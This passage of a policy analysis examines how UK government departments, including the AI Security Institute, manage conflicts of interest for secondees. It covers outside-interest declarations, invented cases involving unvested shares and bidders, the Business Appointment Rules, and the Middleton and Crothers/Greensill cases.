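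The home employer pays any costs the department does not reimburse. That saves public money, but it is also a reason to ask what the employer expects in return. The brochure for digital secondments lists a better understanding of how a central department works as a benefit for employers, and a network of government contacts and the chance to "help shape government thinking" as benefits for secondees. These are ordinary benefits of a staff exchange, but a supplier or a company lobbying for a change in the law would value them highly.

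Both the department and the home employer have duties of confidentiality. The department may not ask the secondee to reveal the employer's secrets, and has to protect any that it learns. The employer may not ask for the department's secrets at any time, including after the secondee returns. Without the employer's commitment, the returning secondee would be the only person bound to confidentiality. Even with it, the department would struggle to prove that a former secondee had used something they remembered, so limiting what the secondee sees is more reliable.

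When the secondment ends, the secondee and the employer must return the department's property and any documents the secondee produced or received. They must permanently delete electronic copies and confirm in writing, with reasonable evidence, that they have done so. In the Welsh system, the recruitment team closes the secondee's IT account and recovers the building pass, whereas nobody was responsible for these tasks in Greensill's case.

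A department may not expect the template to give the secondee, rather than the department or the employer, ownership of the intellectual property in the work. The department gets a permanent licence to use it. A drafting note recommends legal advice if the work is likely to be valuable, as software might be.

### Secondees from suppliers

A secondee from a company that sells to the government may help choose between that company and its competitors. The Cabinet Office covered this risk in its guidance on Procurement Policy Note 04/21, updated in September 2021. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, public bodies had to consider private-sector secondees when assessing conflicts of interest in a procurement and, where necessary, keep them out of dealings with "former employers" for a particular period.

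That wording suits a recruit who has left a supplier better than it suits a secondee, who is still employed by one. Because that tie lasts throughout the secondment, a secondee should stay out of the employer's bids for the whole period.

The Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most new procurements since February 2025, puts much of this into statute. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest and to stop them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage, and must prepare a written conflicts assessment. The duty covers anyone who acts for the public body in the procurement, which would include a secondee. It does not cover policy work, so a secondee who drafts rules for the home employer's market but takes no part in procurement is subject only to the secondment agreement and the guidance on outside interests.

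### How many secondees there are

The Cabinet Office stopped tracking secondments in May 2017 and left the job to departments, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2018). In a June 2021 letter, Rupert McNeil, the government's chief people officer, gave the count of senior secondees that Case had promised MPs. Civil Service World's *Civil Service HR sets up secondments unit* reported that 23 directors and 50 deputy directors were on secondment into the civil service. Twenty of those 73 worked for the Scottish or Welsh governments. Most of the secondees came from elsewhere in the public sector, so few came from private companies, at least at these grades.

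Central records have improved since then. In Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2025), Anna Turley, a Cabinet Office minister, said that the government had collected data since April 2023 and that every ministerial department now responded. The data covers the number of secondees, their grades and the organisations they come from. But when an MP asked for a list by department, grade and outside body, Turley refused because there were so few records that readers could identify individuals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025).

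The template agreement weakens the privacy objection, because in it the secondee and the home employer consent in advance to the department disclosing the secondee's name, employer, work and cost where the law or government policy makes that necessary or desirable. Neither of Turley's answers included a total, which would have identified nobody.

In its annual report, the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 461 requests for exceptions in 2024–25, of which 227 were for secondments. At SCS2 level and above, or the equivalent salary, secondments made up 119 of the 175 requests. The Commission refused eight of the 461 outright and approved another 32 in part. These figures count requests rather than people, include extensions, and leave out secondees whom departments can bring in without asking the Commission. The total has changed little since. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as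 2025 ends*, reported 442 exceptions of all kinds for January to November 2025.

The AI Security Institute recruits through class approvals, which can also be used for secondments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers six months of appointments made under these approvals. The secondees included 12 lawyers at the competition regulator, under a scheme for staff of UK law firms, but only one person from the digital programme. The AI Security Institute's recruits on the list were all temporary appointments, not secondees.

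### The dispute over Emily Middleton

In the summer of 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, DSIT appointed Emily Middleton as a director general, without open competition, to design a new "digital centre" of government. She had previously been seconded to the Labour Party from the consultancy Public Digital. Although she did not join DSIT as a secondee, her case shows how an exception can look like a favour even when the regulator has approved it.

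*Did the Civil Service Commission know about Emily Middleton's "political activity"* (Newman, 2024) reported that Kyle, by then the technology secretary, had received a donation worth over £65,000 to cover Middleton's work for him in opposition. Newman had been a Conservative adviser, but concern extended beyond Labour's opponents. *More transparency is needed to support impartial civil service appointments* (Thomas, 2024) discussed Middleton alongside Ian Corfield, a Labour donor who had also been given a senior civil service job, and called for more openness about such appointments.

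DSIT had asked to appoint Middleton under Exception 4, for people with highly specialist skills, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The Commission instead approved her under Exception 1 because the role was temporary. Exception 1 covers posts that are too urgent or too short for a full competition, and does not require rare skills. Ministers later defended the appointment on grounds of both immediate need and specialist skills, as Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* records. Immediate need is the relevant ground for Exception 1, and it had some force because the government had just reorganised its digital teams. But urgency justifies appointing somebody within weeks more clearly than it justifies an appointment of up to two years, although DSIT promised to keep the length under review.

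Newman asked whether the Commission had known about Middleton's political work. A minister replied that it had received her CV, which mentioned the secondment from Public Digital (Parallel Parliament, *Emily Middleton*, 2025). The Commission could therefore see that she had worked for the party, but the reply does not show whether it knew about the donation. The Commission's position is that political work and donations do not bar anyone from the civil service, and that the department, rather than the Commission, is responsible for background checks and questions of propriety. Officials at DSIT therefore had to assess someone who had recently worked for their own minister.

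The Commission approved the appointment, as it had the power to do, so the case against DSIT is more about appearances than broken rules. A secondment could raise the same suspicion more easily, because Exception 3 requires only a general justification for not running a competition, without any need to show urgency or scarce skills. A minister or manager who already had somebody in mind could ask that person's employer to lend them.

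After the row, the Commission reviewed the 550 appointments by exception that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024, about half the usual number for two months. The review did not cover Middleton's post because it was too senior. It found only two breaches, both minor failures of record keeping at the Foreign Office. But some departments had used the full two years without explaining why, and others had justified an exception by citing their budgets.

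The two breaches offer limited reassurance, because the Commission relied on what departments told it, and most breaches involving exceptions concern extensions, which few of these appointments had reached. Its 2024–25 audits across all departments were a better test. Common serious breaches included failing to get prior approval before appointing highly paid people by exception or extending appointments beyond the limits.

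Since October 2024 the Civil Service Commission has published its approvals of senior exceptions monthly instead of annually. It also asked departments what they had done about the review's recommendations. All 70 organisations replied, according to its *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026). About half had carried out the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

The monthly lists are useful but incomplete. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes an "Industry Secondee" at the Treasury working on reform of the Consumer Credit Act, the law on lending to consumers. The Treasury did not obtain permission to extend the secondment in time, and the Commission approved the extension retrospectively. The list names the secondee but not the home employer, which a reader would need to know to judge whether there was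 a conflict of interest.

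## Declaring outside interests and deciding what to do about them

Departments rely on secondees to declare their outside interests and on managers to decide whether those interests matter. *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* sets out the procedure. The Cabinet Office first issued this guidance in June 2022 and last updated it on 6 November 2024.

Before 2022, resolving a conflict of interest was mostly the individual's responsibility. In the UK government's *Letter from the Cabinet Secretary* (2021), Simon Case explained that if the employer saw a real or perceived conflict, the new civil servant had to resolve it, for example by giving up an outside job. Secondees cannot give up their outside job without ceasing to be secondees.

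### Declaring before the offer

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) applies to civil servants of every grade in departments and their agencies. A footnote in the PDF version counts secondees in senior posts as members of the Senior Civil Service. When the AI Security Institute was still a taskforce, the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told a parliamentary committee that the taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department.

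A department must get the declaration before it offers someone a job or agrees to take them on secondment. For a job, it asks the successful candidate about possible conflicts after the interview, and the appointment depends on resolving them. According to the guidance, declared interests will not prevent most people from joining.

This timing dates from the 2024 update. Under the earlier version, the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests*, people declared their interests when they started work, and asking applicants about them was only good practice. The change matters for secondments because once the home employer has signed an agreement and found cover for the secondee's job, a manager who discovers a conflict will find it hard to call the secondment off.

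The wording for secondments is still a little looser than for jobs. Departments "should follow a similar process" when exploring a secondee's conflicts, and the guidance refers them to the largely unpublished Secondments Playbook for details. The Welsh Government (2026) is more specific and requires managers to send the recruitment team any conditions about conflicts of interest, so that these can be put in the secondment agreement.

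Applicants do not always learn about the rules on outside interests at the start. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, was for researchers who attack the safeguards on companies' AI models and share the results with those companies. It mentions criminal record checks, security clearance and the option of secondment, but not outside interests. The institute may raise the subject later, but an applicant with a large shareholding in an AI company would want to know before starting the six-stage selection process.

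### What counts as an interest

An interest is relevant if people could think it overlaps with or bears on the official's duties. Officials should declare anything that might qualify and let their manager judge whether it does. They must also consider any interests of close family and friends that they can reasonably know about. According to a footnote in the PDF, an estranged sibling would probably not count, but an in-law whom the official sees regularly might, for instance if the in-law works for one of the department's contractors.

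The guidance lists these categories:

- personal relationships
- financial interests
- political activity, which the 2024 update added
- shareholdings
- paid outside work
- voluntary roles
- previous employment
- business interests, such as directorships
- information that someone could use for insider dealing
- interests in procurement
- anything else that people might reasonably consider relevant

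Secondees do not fit this list well. For paid outside work, a manager must consider whether the outside role draws on the same knowledge or skills as the official one, because that "will likely present a conflict of interest". But departments choose secondees because their two jobs draw on the same skills. The Civil Service brochure for digital secondments deals with this by adding a category for overlap between the home role and the secondment role. The central guidance would be better with the same category, because a secondee might not think of their ordinary job as an outside interest.

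The entry on shareholdings also leaves out share options and shares that have yet to vest, which technology companies often give staff as part of their pay. It mentions only shares that an official "holds" in a business in which their team or department has an interest. The general category of financial interests should cover options and unvested shares, but an official could omit them in good faith.

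The Competition and Markets Authority's own policy, *Appendix E* (2026), is clearer. It covers options and other rights over shares, as well as holdings in the main competitors, customers and suppliers of a company under investigation. The regulator usually disregards assets worth less than £10,000. The policy applies to secondees in the same way as to staff.

### The line manager's decision

The line manager usually decides whether each declared interest is relevant and, if so, whether it creates a conflict. The UK government guidance has three classes of conflict:

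- An actual conflict exists where an official's judgement "is or could be impaired or influenced by an extant secondary interest".
- A potential conflict exists where an interest could affect the official's judgement in the future.
- A perceived conflict exists where a reasonable person could think that an interest affects the official's judgement.

An actual conflict must be removed. The manager can change the official's responsibilities, keep them out of a decision, or have them sell the shares or give up the outside role. A potential or perceived conflict may continue if the manager mitigates it effectively, for example by monitoring more closely, revising the work plan or telling the others involved in the decision. The manager may also conclude that an interest is relevant but harmless.

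Much therefore depends on the label, and public bodies define the labels differently. Under the central guidance, an existing interest is an actual conflict if it could impair judgement. The Competition and Markets Authority uses the term only when an interest does impair or influence judgement. The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), a guide for public bodies from the government's auditor, says there is no need to separate actual from perceived conflicts, because officials must declare and mitigate both.

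The auditor's approach avoids arguments over how to label a conflict, but it drops the rule that some conflicts must end. The central guidance keeps that rule, so a manager who wants an expert on a project has a reason to call the conflict "perceived" rather than actual. Under the guidance's wording, the manager should treat the conflict as actual if the interest exists today and the work could affect it.

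Managers should consider how they would explain their decision to a judge or defend it in public. They record the decision on the declaration form, along with their reasons and any mitigations, and review it whenever the official changes roles. The National Audit Office recommends that they also record the relationships involved, who agreed the mitigations and whether anyone more senior reviewed them. If a manager writes only "recused from company matters" on the form, the next manager will not know whether the official may see test results for the company's competitors.

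Having a second colleague check the manager's proposal is good practice but not compulsory. In difficult cases the manager can consult the senior official responsible for declarations, usually the HR director. If the manager and the official cannot agree, the case goes to more senior managers and ultimately to the permanent secretary, who may take advice from the Cabinet Office. The department's decision is final. Some cases begin with the permanent secretary. According to the UK government, the permanent secretary agreed mitigations directly with Ian Hogarth, the AI Safety Institute's chair.

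The line manager understands the work best but also needs somebody to do it, which could bias their decision. The guidance says an independent decision-maker will sometimes be necessary but does not specify when. One obvious case is a proposal that a secondee test their home employer's product. Greensill's request to Heywood about Carillion was another.

### First invented case: a researcher with unvested shares

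In this invented example, an AI company seconds a researcher to the AI Security Institute for 12 months. She has 10,000 unvested shares in the company, which will become hers in stages if she keeps working there. At £200 each, the shares are worth £2 million, and the 2,500 that will vest during the secondment are worth £500,000. The institute asks her to test her company's new model and a rival's.

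The £500,000 is more than three times the top salary in the institute's September advertisement, £145,000, and 50 times the Competition and Markets Authority's threshold. If news of a test result moved the share price by 5%, the value of the shares vesting that year would change by £25,000, and the value of her whole holding by £100,000.

When she tests her own company's model, both her job and her shares create actual conflicts. A finding that delayed the model's release could harm the company that decides her pay and reduce the value of her shares. Her unvested shares also create an actual conflict, though a manager might class it as potential because she does not own them yet. She already has a right to them, and its value already depends on how the company does. This includes the 7,500 shares that vest after she goes back.

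Testing the rival's model is also an actual conflict, because a damaging report on it could help her own company. She would also see a competitor's product before its release, which her colleagues at that company would value. If either company is listed on a stock exchange, trading on what she learns could be a crime.

| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to colleagues | They know to check her work for bias | Every conflict, so it is not enough by itself |
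| Recusal from her own company's test | She cannot soften its results | Her interest in the rival's results and her access to its model |
| Recusal from both tests | She cannot influence either result | The risk that she hears about the tests from the colleagues running them |
| Reassignment for the year | She works on something else, away from both tests | Some general influence, and less use of her expertise |
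| Sale of shares | She no longer gains from the 2,500 shares once she has sold them | Her job and 7,500 unvested shares worth £1.5 million |

Selling shares is the least effective option in this case, although it would work well for an official with an ordinary shareholding. She generally cannot sell shares before they vest. If all 2,500 vest on the last day of the secondment, a promise to sell them does not reduce her interest in the company while she is at the institute. If they vest in four equal batches, she can sell £125,000 worth each quarter, but her unvested shares still give her an interest in the company's success. She could give up the shares altogether, but few people would give up £2 million to spend a year in government. The company could suspend vesting during the secondment, but that would only postpone the payment.

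Boardman suggested in 2021 that the government consider rules on civil servants' dealings in securities. The central guidance warns officials about insider dealing but doesn't set rules for trading. Such rules would help with shares an official is free to trade, but not with unvested shares.

Recusal works only if it covers the research. Someone more senior will probably make any formal decision about the model, so if she promised only to withdraw from "decisions", she could still run the test on which the decision rests. The Competition and Markets Authority, by contrast, recognises that staff who contribute research and advice may be substantively involved in a decision.

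The best answer is to reassign her to work that involves neither company's model, and to block her access to both sets of results. She could, for example, build general software for running tests. A potential conflict would remain, because a test can favour the kind of model its designer knows best. The guidance allows mitigation in this case. Her colleagues would know who employs her, and a researcher with no tie to her company would review her designs.

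This solution has a drawback, since the institute presumably wanted her for her knowledge of advanced models. Before agreeing to the secondment, the institute should therefore decide whether the remaining work is worth a year of her time.

### Second invented case: a secondee from a bidder

This case is also invented. A research nonprofit seconds a specialist in AI testing to the institute for a year. He owns no shares. The nonprofit often bids for the institute's research contracts and plans to bid for one that the institute will advertise six months into his secondment.

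He should declare his job as paid outside work and the expected bid as a procurement interest. Procurement interests include indirect financial interests, and his future salary may depend partly on the nonprofit winning such contracts.

The type of conflict depends on what the institute asks him to do. The conflict is actual if he helps write the planned contract's specification, scores the bids or can see competitors' prices. If he works on an unrelated subject and has no access to procurement papers, the conflict over that contract may be only perceived, because other bidders could still suspect him of helping his employer. The conflict is potential for other contracts that the institute has not yet planned but the nonprofit might bid for.

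He has no shares to sell, so the nearest equivalent would be for the nonprofit to stay out of the competition. That would reduce the nonprofit's income and might deprive the institute of its best bidder. Disclosure is enough for a general discussion of research priorities but not for work on the contract. He has to recuse himself well before the bids arrive, because the person who writes a specification can favour one bidder without scoring any bids. If planning and buying research is most of his job, repeated recusals will be impractical and the institute should give him different work.

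The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, has a useful model for its own senior secondees, whose home institutions may apply to it for money. It divides their work into three levels. They can join high-level discussions of strategy if their declarations are up to date. They can contribute expertise to the strategy for a particular field, but take no part in formal decisions that could benefit themselves, their institutions or their collaborators. They stay out of designing funding opportunities and awarding money in their own areas of expertise, though they may check whether the documents are clear.

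Under this model, the specialist could help the institute decide which problems in AI testing deserve attention, but he could not shape the contract or choose the winner.

The top level is arguably too generous. EPSRC's examples include the place of AI in a bid for government money, and a larger AI budget would benefit most AI research groups, including a secondee's own. That may be acceptable when the benefit is spread across hundreds of university departments. But where only a few organisations can do the work, a decision to spend more on it could be worth a great deal to each of them, and disclosure would be a weak safeguard.

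The nonprofit also has a reason to want clear limits. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body must exclude a bidder if a conflict of interest gives that bidder an unfair advantage that nothing can mitigate. Careless use of the secondee could therefore lose his employer the contract.

A secondee from a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI laws has an interest when advising on those laws, even if no contract or other money is involved. The Competition and Markets Authority's policy covers senior roles in nonprofits, paid or unpaid, and strong public statements on a question the official will help to decide. Officials may start with an opinion, as long as they can still decide with an open mind.

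### When the home employer is the interest

A secondee can sell shares and stay away from a contract, but they are still employed by their home organisation, which expects them back. The guidance's most complete remedy for a conflicting outside role is to give up the role. A secondee who gave up their home job would have to leave the department or join the civil service by another route, so in practice the department can only limit what the secondee works on.

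Limits work well for identifiable tasks, such as a particular test or contract, but less well for general influence. At a meeting about which risks the institute should study next, a secondee from an AI company might favour those the company already handles well. The secondee may not notice the bias, and there is no single decision to withdraw from. The department can tell everyone at the meeting who employs the secondee and make sure people with other backgrounds attend, but it can do little more.

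Before agreeing to a secondment, the department should list the planned work and cross out everything that could significantly affect the home employer or its direct competitors. An engineer from a supermarket could still do nearly all of the institute's work, but a researcher from a leading AI company would be excluded from much of the testing, because the institute tests that company and its competitors. If too little work is left, the institute should look for someone willing to resign from their employer and join the civil service. A former employer can still affect an official's judgement, but less than a current one.

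### Boardman's pre-appointment rule

Boardman thought that civil servants could be biased, or look biased, when they dealt with a company they had worked for, even if they had nothing to gain. He recommended a fixed rule that they should not deal with or promote a former employer for a period after joining the civil service.

Boardman proposed detailed restrictions for people who join the Senior Civil Service from the private sector. For their first two years, they would take no part in any procurement in which their previous employer had an interest. They would also have to declare the old job and get their line manager's approval before working on policy that affected that employer. Boardman compared this to the United States, where he understood that some officials face similar restrictions for one or two years.

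The government did not adopt the rule. Its 2023 reply, *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government*, said that its new guidance dealt with Boardman's concerns "without introducing mandatory rules". The Institute for Government's *The government's response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life* lists the recommendation as rejected. The 2024 update did not add the rule either. New officials must declare relevant previous jobs, particularly in their early years in the civil service, but the guidance sets no period during which they must avoid a former employer.

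The government's reply was weak when it was written. Its main example was that departments should, as good practice, consider asking applicants about their interests, which could reveal a former employer but would not keep the new official away from it. The 2024 update partly fixed this by requiring the manager to learn about the former employer and resolve any conflict before making an offer. The manager still decides what, if anything, the official should avoid.

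A good argument for a fixed rule is that a manager who has just recruited an expert is badly placed to judge how much of the expert's work to forbid. With a fixed rule, the manager would have less to decide, and the recruit would know before accepting the job which work was closed to them. Durrant (2021), in *The Boardman review*, supported "clear water between a new official and their previous employer". Consistency is another argument for a fixed rule, because the Business Appointment Rules can restrict what officials do for up to two years after they leave, while no fixed period applies when they arrive.

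Greensill's move from Citibank shows the problem Boardman had in mind, but the proposed rule would not have applied to Greensill because it was for civil servants and he was an unpaid adviser. The rule's term "former employer" also does not describe a secondee's home employer.

The main objection is that such a rule would keep experts from the work they were hired to do. The UK government made a similar point about jobs after government in its 2023 response, arguing that automatic bans could be "a fetter on porosity", meaning they could discourage people from moving between the public and private sectors. The objection would have some force at the AI Security Institute, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and someone who worked on one company's safeguards may know their weaknesses better than anyone else. A two-year ban could also last for an entire secondment, since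 two years is the normal limit.

Boardman's proposal would have caused little of this damage. Testing a model is not procurement or, in the ordinary sense, policy work, and most of the institute's researchers are below the Senior Civil Service. A new director from an AI company would have had to stay out of purchases involving that company, which is a small loss, and would have needed permission to work on policy affecting it. But the proposal would also have let a researcher test a former employer's model in their first week. The objection is much stronger against a wider rule banning such testing.

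The Competition and Markets Authority has a rule that would suit the institute better than either a ban or the present discretion. During their first year, the authority's staff must report when they work on a case that involves a former employer or one of that employer's competitors. The compliance officer then decides, in consultation with managers, whether they can continue, and may keep them off the case for 12 months or longer. This makes the check compulsory without imposing an automatic ban, and the manager who needs the work done does not make the decision. At the institute, a company's former employee could explain how the company's safeguards work while other researchers ran the tests and wrote up the results.

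## Leaving government or returning to the home employer

While an official works for a department, a manager can keep them away from a former employer. Once the official leaves, the department must rely on the duty of confidentiality and the Business Appointment Rules. The government designed the Rules for officials who resign and join another organisation, and the Rules barely cover secondees.

### Who has to apply

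The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, last updated on 13 October 2025, address three risks. The hope of a job with a particular company might influence an official's work. A former official might exploit sensitive information or contacts in government. A company might gain an improper advantage by hiring somebody who knows about unannounced policy or a competitor's commercial secrets. The risk to competitors' secrets is probably the most serious for the AI Security Institute, which tests rival companies' models.

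The Rules apply to members of the Senior Civil Service for two years after their last day of paid service, and normally to more junior civil servants for one year. In exceptional cases, a department can extend the one-year period to two years for a particular junior role. If an official leaves while on temporary promotion, the higher grade counts.

Directors general and permanent secretaries must apply before taking any new job, including an unpaid one. Officials at SCS2 and below apply only if at least one of these is true:

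- In their last two years, they worked on policy affecting the new employer, or saw unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting it.
- In their last two years, they were responsible for regulatory or other decisions affecting it.
- They had any official dealings with it in their last two years.
- They had continued or repeated dealings with it at any time in their civil service career.
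- They had access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors.
- The new job involves lobbying the government.
- The new job is consultancy in a field where they dealt with outside bodies in their last two years.

The item about competitors has no time limit, so a researcher who saw one company's unreleased model four years ago still has to apply before joining a rival, even if most of what they saw is now public.

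Departments decide applications from SCS2 and below, and should consult the secretary of state about especially sensitive ones. For directors general and permanent secretaries, the Civil Service Commission advises and the Prime Minister decides. Civil servants at every grade should get any approval they need before accepting or announcing a job. But the process starts only when the leaver raises the matter, and a junior researcher may not realise that a few meetings with a company count as official dealings.

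### What conditions a leaver can face

A department or the Commission can impose a waiting period, ban the leaver from lobbying, or keep them out of certain work. Conditions can last up to two years from the last day of paid service, so a director general who joins a company nine months after that day would face at most 15 months of restrictions there.

Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months after leaving before taking an outside job. As a general principle, they and directors general are also banned from lobbying government for two years. Separate Cabinet Office guidance, also titled *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, adds standard conditions that bar people in these grades from working on bids for government contracts or funding, and from ever using privileged information.

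The lobbying ban still allows ordinary contact with government. A former official may answer official requests, supply facts or respond to a formal consultation, but may not ask for a meeting, make introductions or press for a decision. A former official working at an AI company could explain how a model works if the institute asked, but could not call former colleagues there to argue for a different test.

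Where the old and new jobs overlap closely, a department or the Commission can bar the leaver from particular subjects or sectors. If no condition would be enough, it can advise that the job is unsuitable. Under the guidance, former officials should not normally work in a sector for which they had "regulatory or commercial responsibility". That would plainly affect someone who bought AI systems for the government, but it is less clear that it affects the institute's researchers, who test models without regulating the companies.

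Under the guidance, returning to a former profession or career may also reduce the risks. This is reasonable where the concern is that a job is a reward, since an engineer who goes back to engineering had the skills before joining government. But it doesn't reduce the risk from confidential information. A researcher who left an AI company, tested a competitor's models while in government and then went back would know more of value to the company than when they left.

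When a leaver must wait before starting a new job, the department should first look for other work for them and, if there is none, can consider paying them to wait. At £145,000 a year, the highest salary in the institute's September advertisement, three months would cost £36,250 before pension contributions and employer's taxes. That is not much to protect test results on a rival's unreleased model, but the institute could not afford to do it for every leaver.

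### Does a secondee going home have to apply?

As worded, the Rules probably do not cover a company researcher on secondment to the institute. They apply to "all civil servants", and the list that follows includes civil servants on secondment to other organisations but does not mention researchers seconded from companies. A civil servant seconded from the institute to an AI company would therefore still have to follow the Rules.

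That omission does not settle the matter, because official documents differ on whether inward secondees are civil servants. The Civil Service Commission's *BARs Policy Review* (2026), a consultation on changing the Rules, says the Rules cover "those on secondment" without specifying whether the secondment is inward or outward. The Civil Service model policy says that someone coming in "will not be a current civil servant".

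Even if a secondee counts as a civil servant, the wording of the Rules is hard to apply to their return. The Rules require an application for a "new appointment or employment", but the secondee is going back to a job they already had. The two-year and one-year periods run from the last day of paid civil service employment, and a secondee on the home employer's payroll has no such day in the ordinary sense. A secondee who joined a competitor instead of returning would be taking a new job, so the only doubt would be whether they counted as a civil servant.

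The purpose of the Rules suggests the opposite, because they are meant to stop the prospect of a job from influencing officials, and a secondee already has the job. The Civil Service brochure for digital secondments lists opportunities for returning secondees to share what they have learned with colleagues at home. They can harmlessly describe how departments manage digital projects, but telling colleagues how a competitor's safeguards fail would be harmful.

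The secondment agreement can cover much of what the Business Appointment Rules do not. The Welsh Government uses its agreement to set conditions under the Rules and to deal with conflicts of interest, and gives secondees the principles of the Rules before they sign. This is sensible because the department settles the restrictions at the start and does not have to work out later whether the secondee should have applied under the Rules.

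For a researcher on loan from an AI company, the agreement could set three limits on the return:

- For six months, the researcher does not work on products that compete with any model they tested.
- For a year, they do not lobby the department or help with bids for its contracts.
- For the last three months of the secondment, they have no access to results on unreleased models.

The last limit is the easiest to enforce, because the department controls its own files. The *Inward Secondment Agreement* of Defra, the environment department, already has a clause of this kind. If either party thinks an area of work creates a conflict, the secondee's involvement "will be limited or avoided as appropriate". A department could apply such a clause more strictly as the return date approaches.

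A waiting period would be awkward, since the home employer would have to pay the researcher to stay away from work. Restricting the researcher's tasks gives similar protection at less cost.

One clear advantage of the agreement over the Rules is that the home employer signs it. Under the Rules, the department only informs a new employer of the conditions, whereas a company that signs an agreement can itself promise to keep the researcher off certain projects. If it breaks the promise, the department can sue it or refuse its future secondees.

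The restrictions should also apply no matter how the secondment ends. Under the Welsh policy, the home employer can recall a secondee with four weeks' notice, so a company could bring a researcher back soon after they had seen information useful to it.

### Four invented leavers

Suppose four people leave the institute or its parent department on 31 March 2027 and start work at the same AI company the next day. The first is an engineer at Grade 7, two grades below the Senior Civil Service, who tested models from the company and a competitor. The second is a research lead at SCS1 who managed that work. The third is a director general who oversaw AI policy. The fourth is a researcher whom the company had seconded to the institute for a year.

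| Leaver | Rules apply until | Application | Who decides | Limits to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 7 engineer | 31 March 2028 | Required, because of dealings with the company and access to a competitor's information | The department | Possibly a short wait or a bar on related products |
| SCS1 research lead | 31 March 2029 | Required, for the same reasons | The department, after consulting the secretary of state if the case is especially sensitive | The same, and perhaps a lobbying ban |
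| Director general | 31 March 2029 | Always required | The Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice | A two-year lobbying ban, no work on government bids, and probably a wait or a narrower job |
| Secondee going home | Unclear | Probably not required | The department and the company, when they sign the agreement | Whatever the agreement contains |

The first three could not really start the next day unless they had approval by then. The secondee could.

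The engineer has the shortest restriction of the three civil servants. If the engineer spent a year at a university and then joined the company, they would not need to apply for the second move, but a research lead who did the same would still be restricted for another year. Departments publish summaries of their decisions for SCS1 and SCS2, but the Rules do not require this for lower grades.

Grade is a good guide to the risk from lobbying, because senior officials have better contacts, but a poor guide to how much technical knowledge they have. The institute could partly correct this by using the exception for junior roles to apply the Rules for two years to people who test unreleased models. It would need to tell candidates about this before they accepted the job.

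### Bill Crothers and the second job

In the Greensill affair, a senior official's outside job fell outside the Rules because he started it before he left government. The official, Bill Crothers, was the government's chief commercial officer, in charge of how departments buy from private companies. In the summer of 2015 he planned to leave for advisory roles and directorships, and Lex Greensill had invited him to join his company. But John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, wanted Crothers to keep working on the government's commercial skills.

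According to Boardman, Crothers first proposed to resign and come back part-time as a contractor. Crothers said that Sue Gray, the head of propriety and ethics, advised against leaving and returning immediately, and suggested that he stay on shorter hours and use the free time for outside roles. Gray recalled this as one of several options they discussed. Boardman understood that she could only advise, and that the permanent secretary and the HR director had to approve. He found no record that either did.

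On 1 September Crothers cut his hours to five days a fortnight, and that month he became an adviser to Greensill Capital's board. He had assured Gray that the company did no business with the government. But he dealt with the government's large suppliers, and Greensill wanted companies like these as customers.

Crothers left the civil service at the end of November and served a three-month paid waiting period. The period was meant to separate his government work from his next job, which he already had.

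In December Crothers drafted an application to ACOBA, the committee that then advised on senior leavers, because he still hoped to return as a contractor. An official warned him that the committee might ask about his other roles. He replied that he did not "want to complicate things by mentioning Greensill Capital", since Gray had told him that role needed no further approval. He never became a contractor or submitted the form.

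In August 2016 Crothers became a director of Greensill Capital, again without applying. Crothers (2021) told ACOBA that the directorship was "not a substantial change" and that officials had expected it when they agreed to the advisory role. Boardman concluded that it was a new appointment and did need an application, but he could see why Crothers had thought otherwise, because Crothers said his hours and pay had not increased. But Crothers also told the Treasury by email that ACOBA had "formally cleared and approved" his role, which was untrue.

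When ACOBA asked for an explanation in March 2021, Chisholm (2021), the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, replied that most of the people in post at the time had moved on. ACOBA (2021) then described how Crothers had become an adviser under the department's internal conflicts policy while still a civil servant. Civil Service World's *Watchdog sets out ‘concern’ over Crothers’s Greensill job* reported that ACOBA's chair, Lord Pickles, later complained of a "lack of transparency".

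The Rules covered jobs that people took after leaving, and departments handled second jobs internally. Under Boardman's reading, an official who kept a second job after leaving did not have to apply unless the role changed substantively. A senior official could therefore start a post-government career before leaving and avoid independent scrutiny. Under the Civil Service Management Code, departments were supposed to treat second jobs in line with the Rules, but no one outside the departments checked whether they did.

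Few officials could have used this gap. In April 2021 departments identified fewer than 100 senior civil servants with paid second jobs, some in tutoring or fitness instruction, and found no conflicts. Pickles told MPs that second jobs were fairly common lower down but unusual at Crothers's level. The gap remains in the 2025 Rules, which still apply only to jobs that people "intend to take up after they have left", so the safeguard is the department's decision on the second job.

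A secondee's position is much like Crothers's, because the home job also exists before the government work ends. If the home employer made a returning researcher its head of government relations, Boardman's reasoning suggests this would be a new appointment. The researcher would have to recognise this, which Crothers did not do. A secondment agreement could avoid the problem by requiring the employer to tell the department about any change of role in the year after the return.

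### Contract terms or a new law

Civil servants' terms of employment already require them to follow the Rules, but a department cannot discipline someone who has left. The contract also does not set out the particular restrictions, because a department or the Commission decides those only when the person applies.

*Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance*, the second part of Boardman's review, covers post-employment restrictions in its eleventh recommendation and ACOBA in its twelfth. Boardman called for restrictive covenants, contract terms that limit what employees do after they leave. The Institute for Government supported the idea because both sides would know the restrictions in advance. It returned to the subject when Gray left to work for the Labour Party. She and the party promised to follow ACOBA's advice, but they could have ignored it without penalty.

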